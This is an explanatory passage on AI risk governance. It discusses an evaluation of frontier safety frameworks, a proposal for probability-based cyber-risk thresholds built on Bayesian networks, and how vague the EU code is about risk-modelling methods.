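Companies rarely explain why they don't follow the practice of other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0 percent for justifying departures from the risk levels other industries tolerate. It gave the same company 25 percent for defining the test results that would trigger action. The company's framework named biology tests, for example, but not which scores would be worrying.

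Some researchers are trying to make the limits themselves more precise. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes replacing verbal descriptions with testable thresholds based on probabilities and linked to actual harms. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events in which the probability of each event depends on others. A network can include the fact that an AI system good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next, so it can account for the kind of shared cause that the reactor study underestimated. But experts still have to supply many of the probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that getting well-calibrated estimates from them is difficult.

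Jackson and colleagues propose independent evaluation, and disclosure with different amounts of detail for different readers. Their open problems include how to question experts, combine several models and validate the results. They also point out that the EU code requires "state of the art" risk modeling methods without saying which methods qualify, and that researchers have not agreed on any. Two companies could therefore follow the code, start from the same evidence and still report ranges on opposite sides of a limit.
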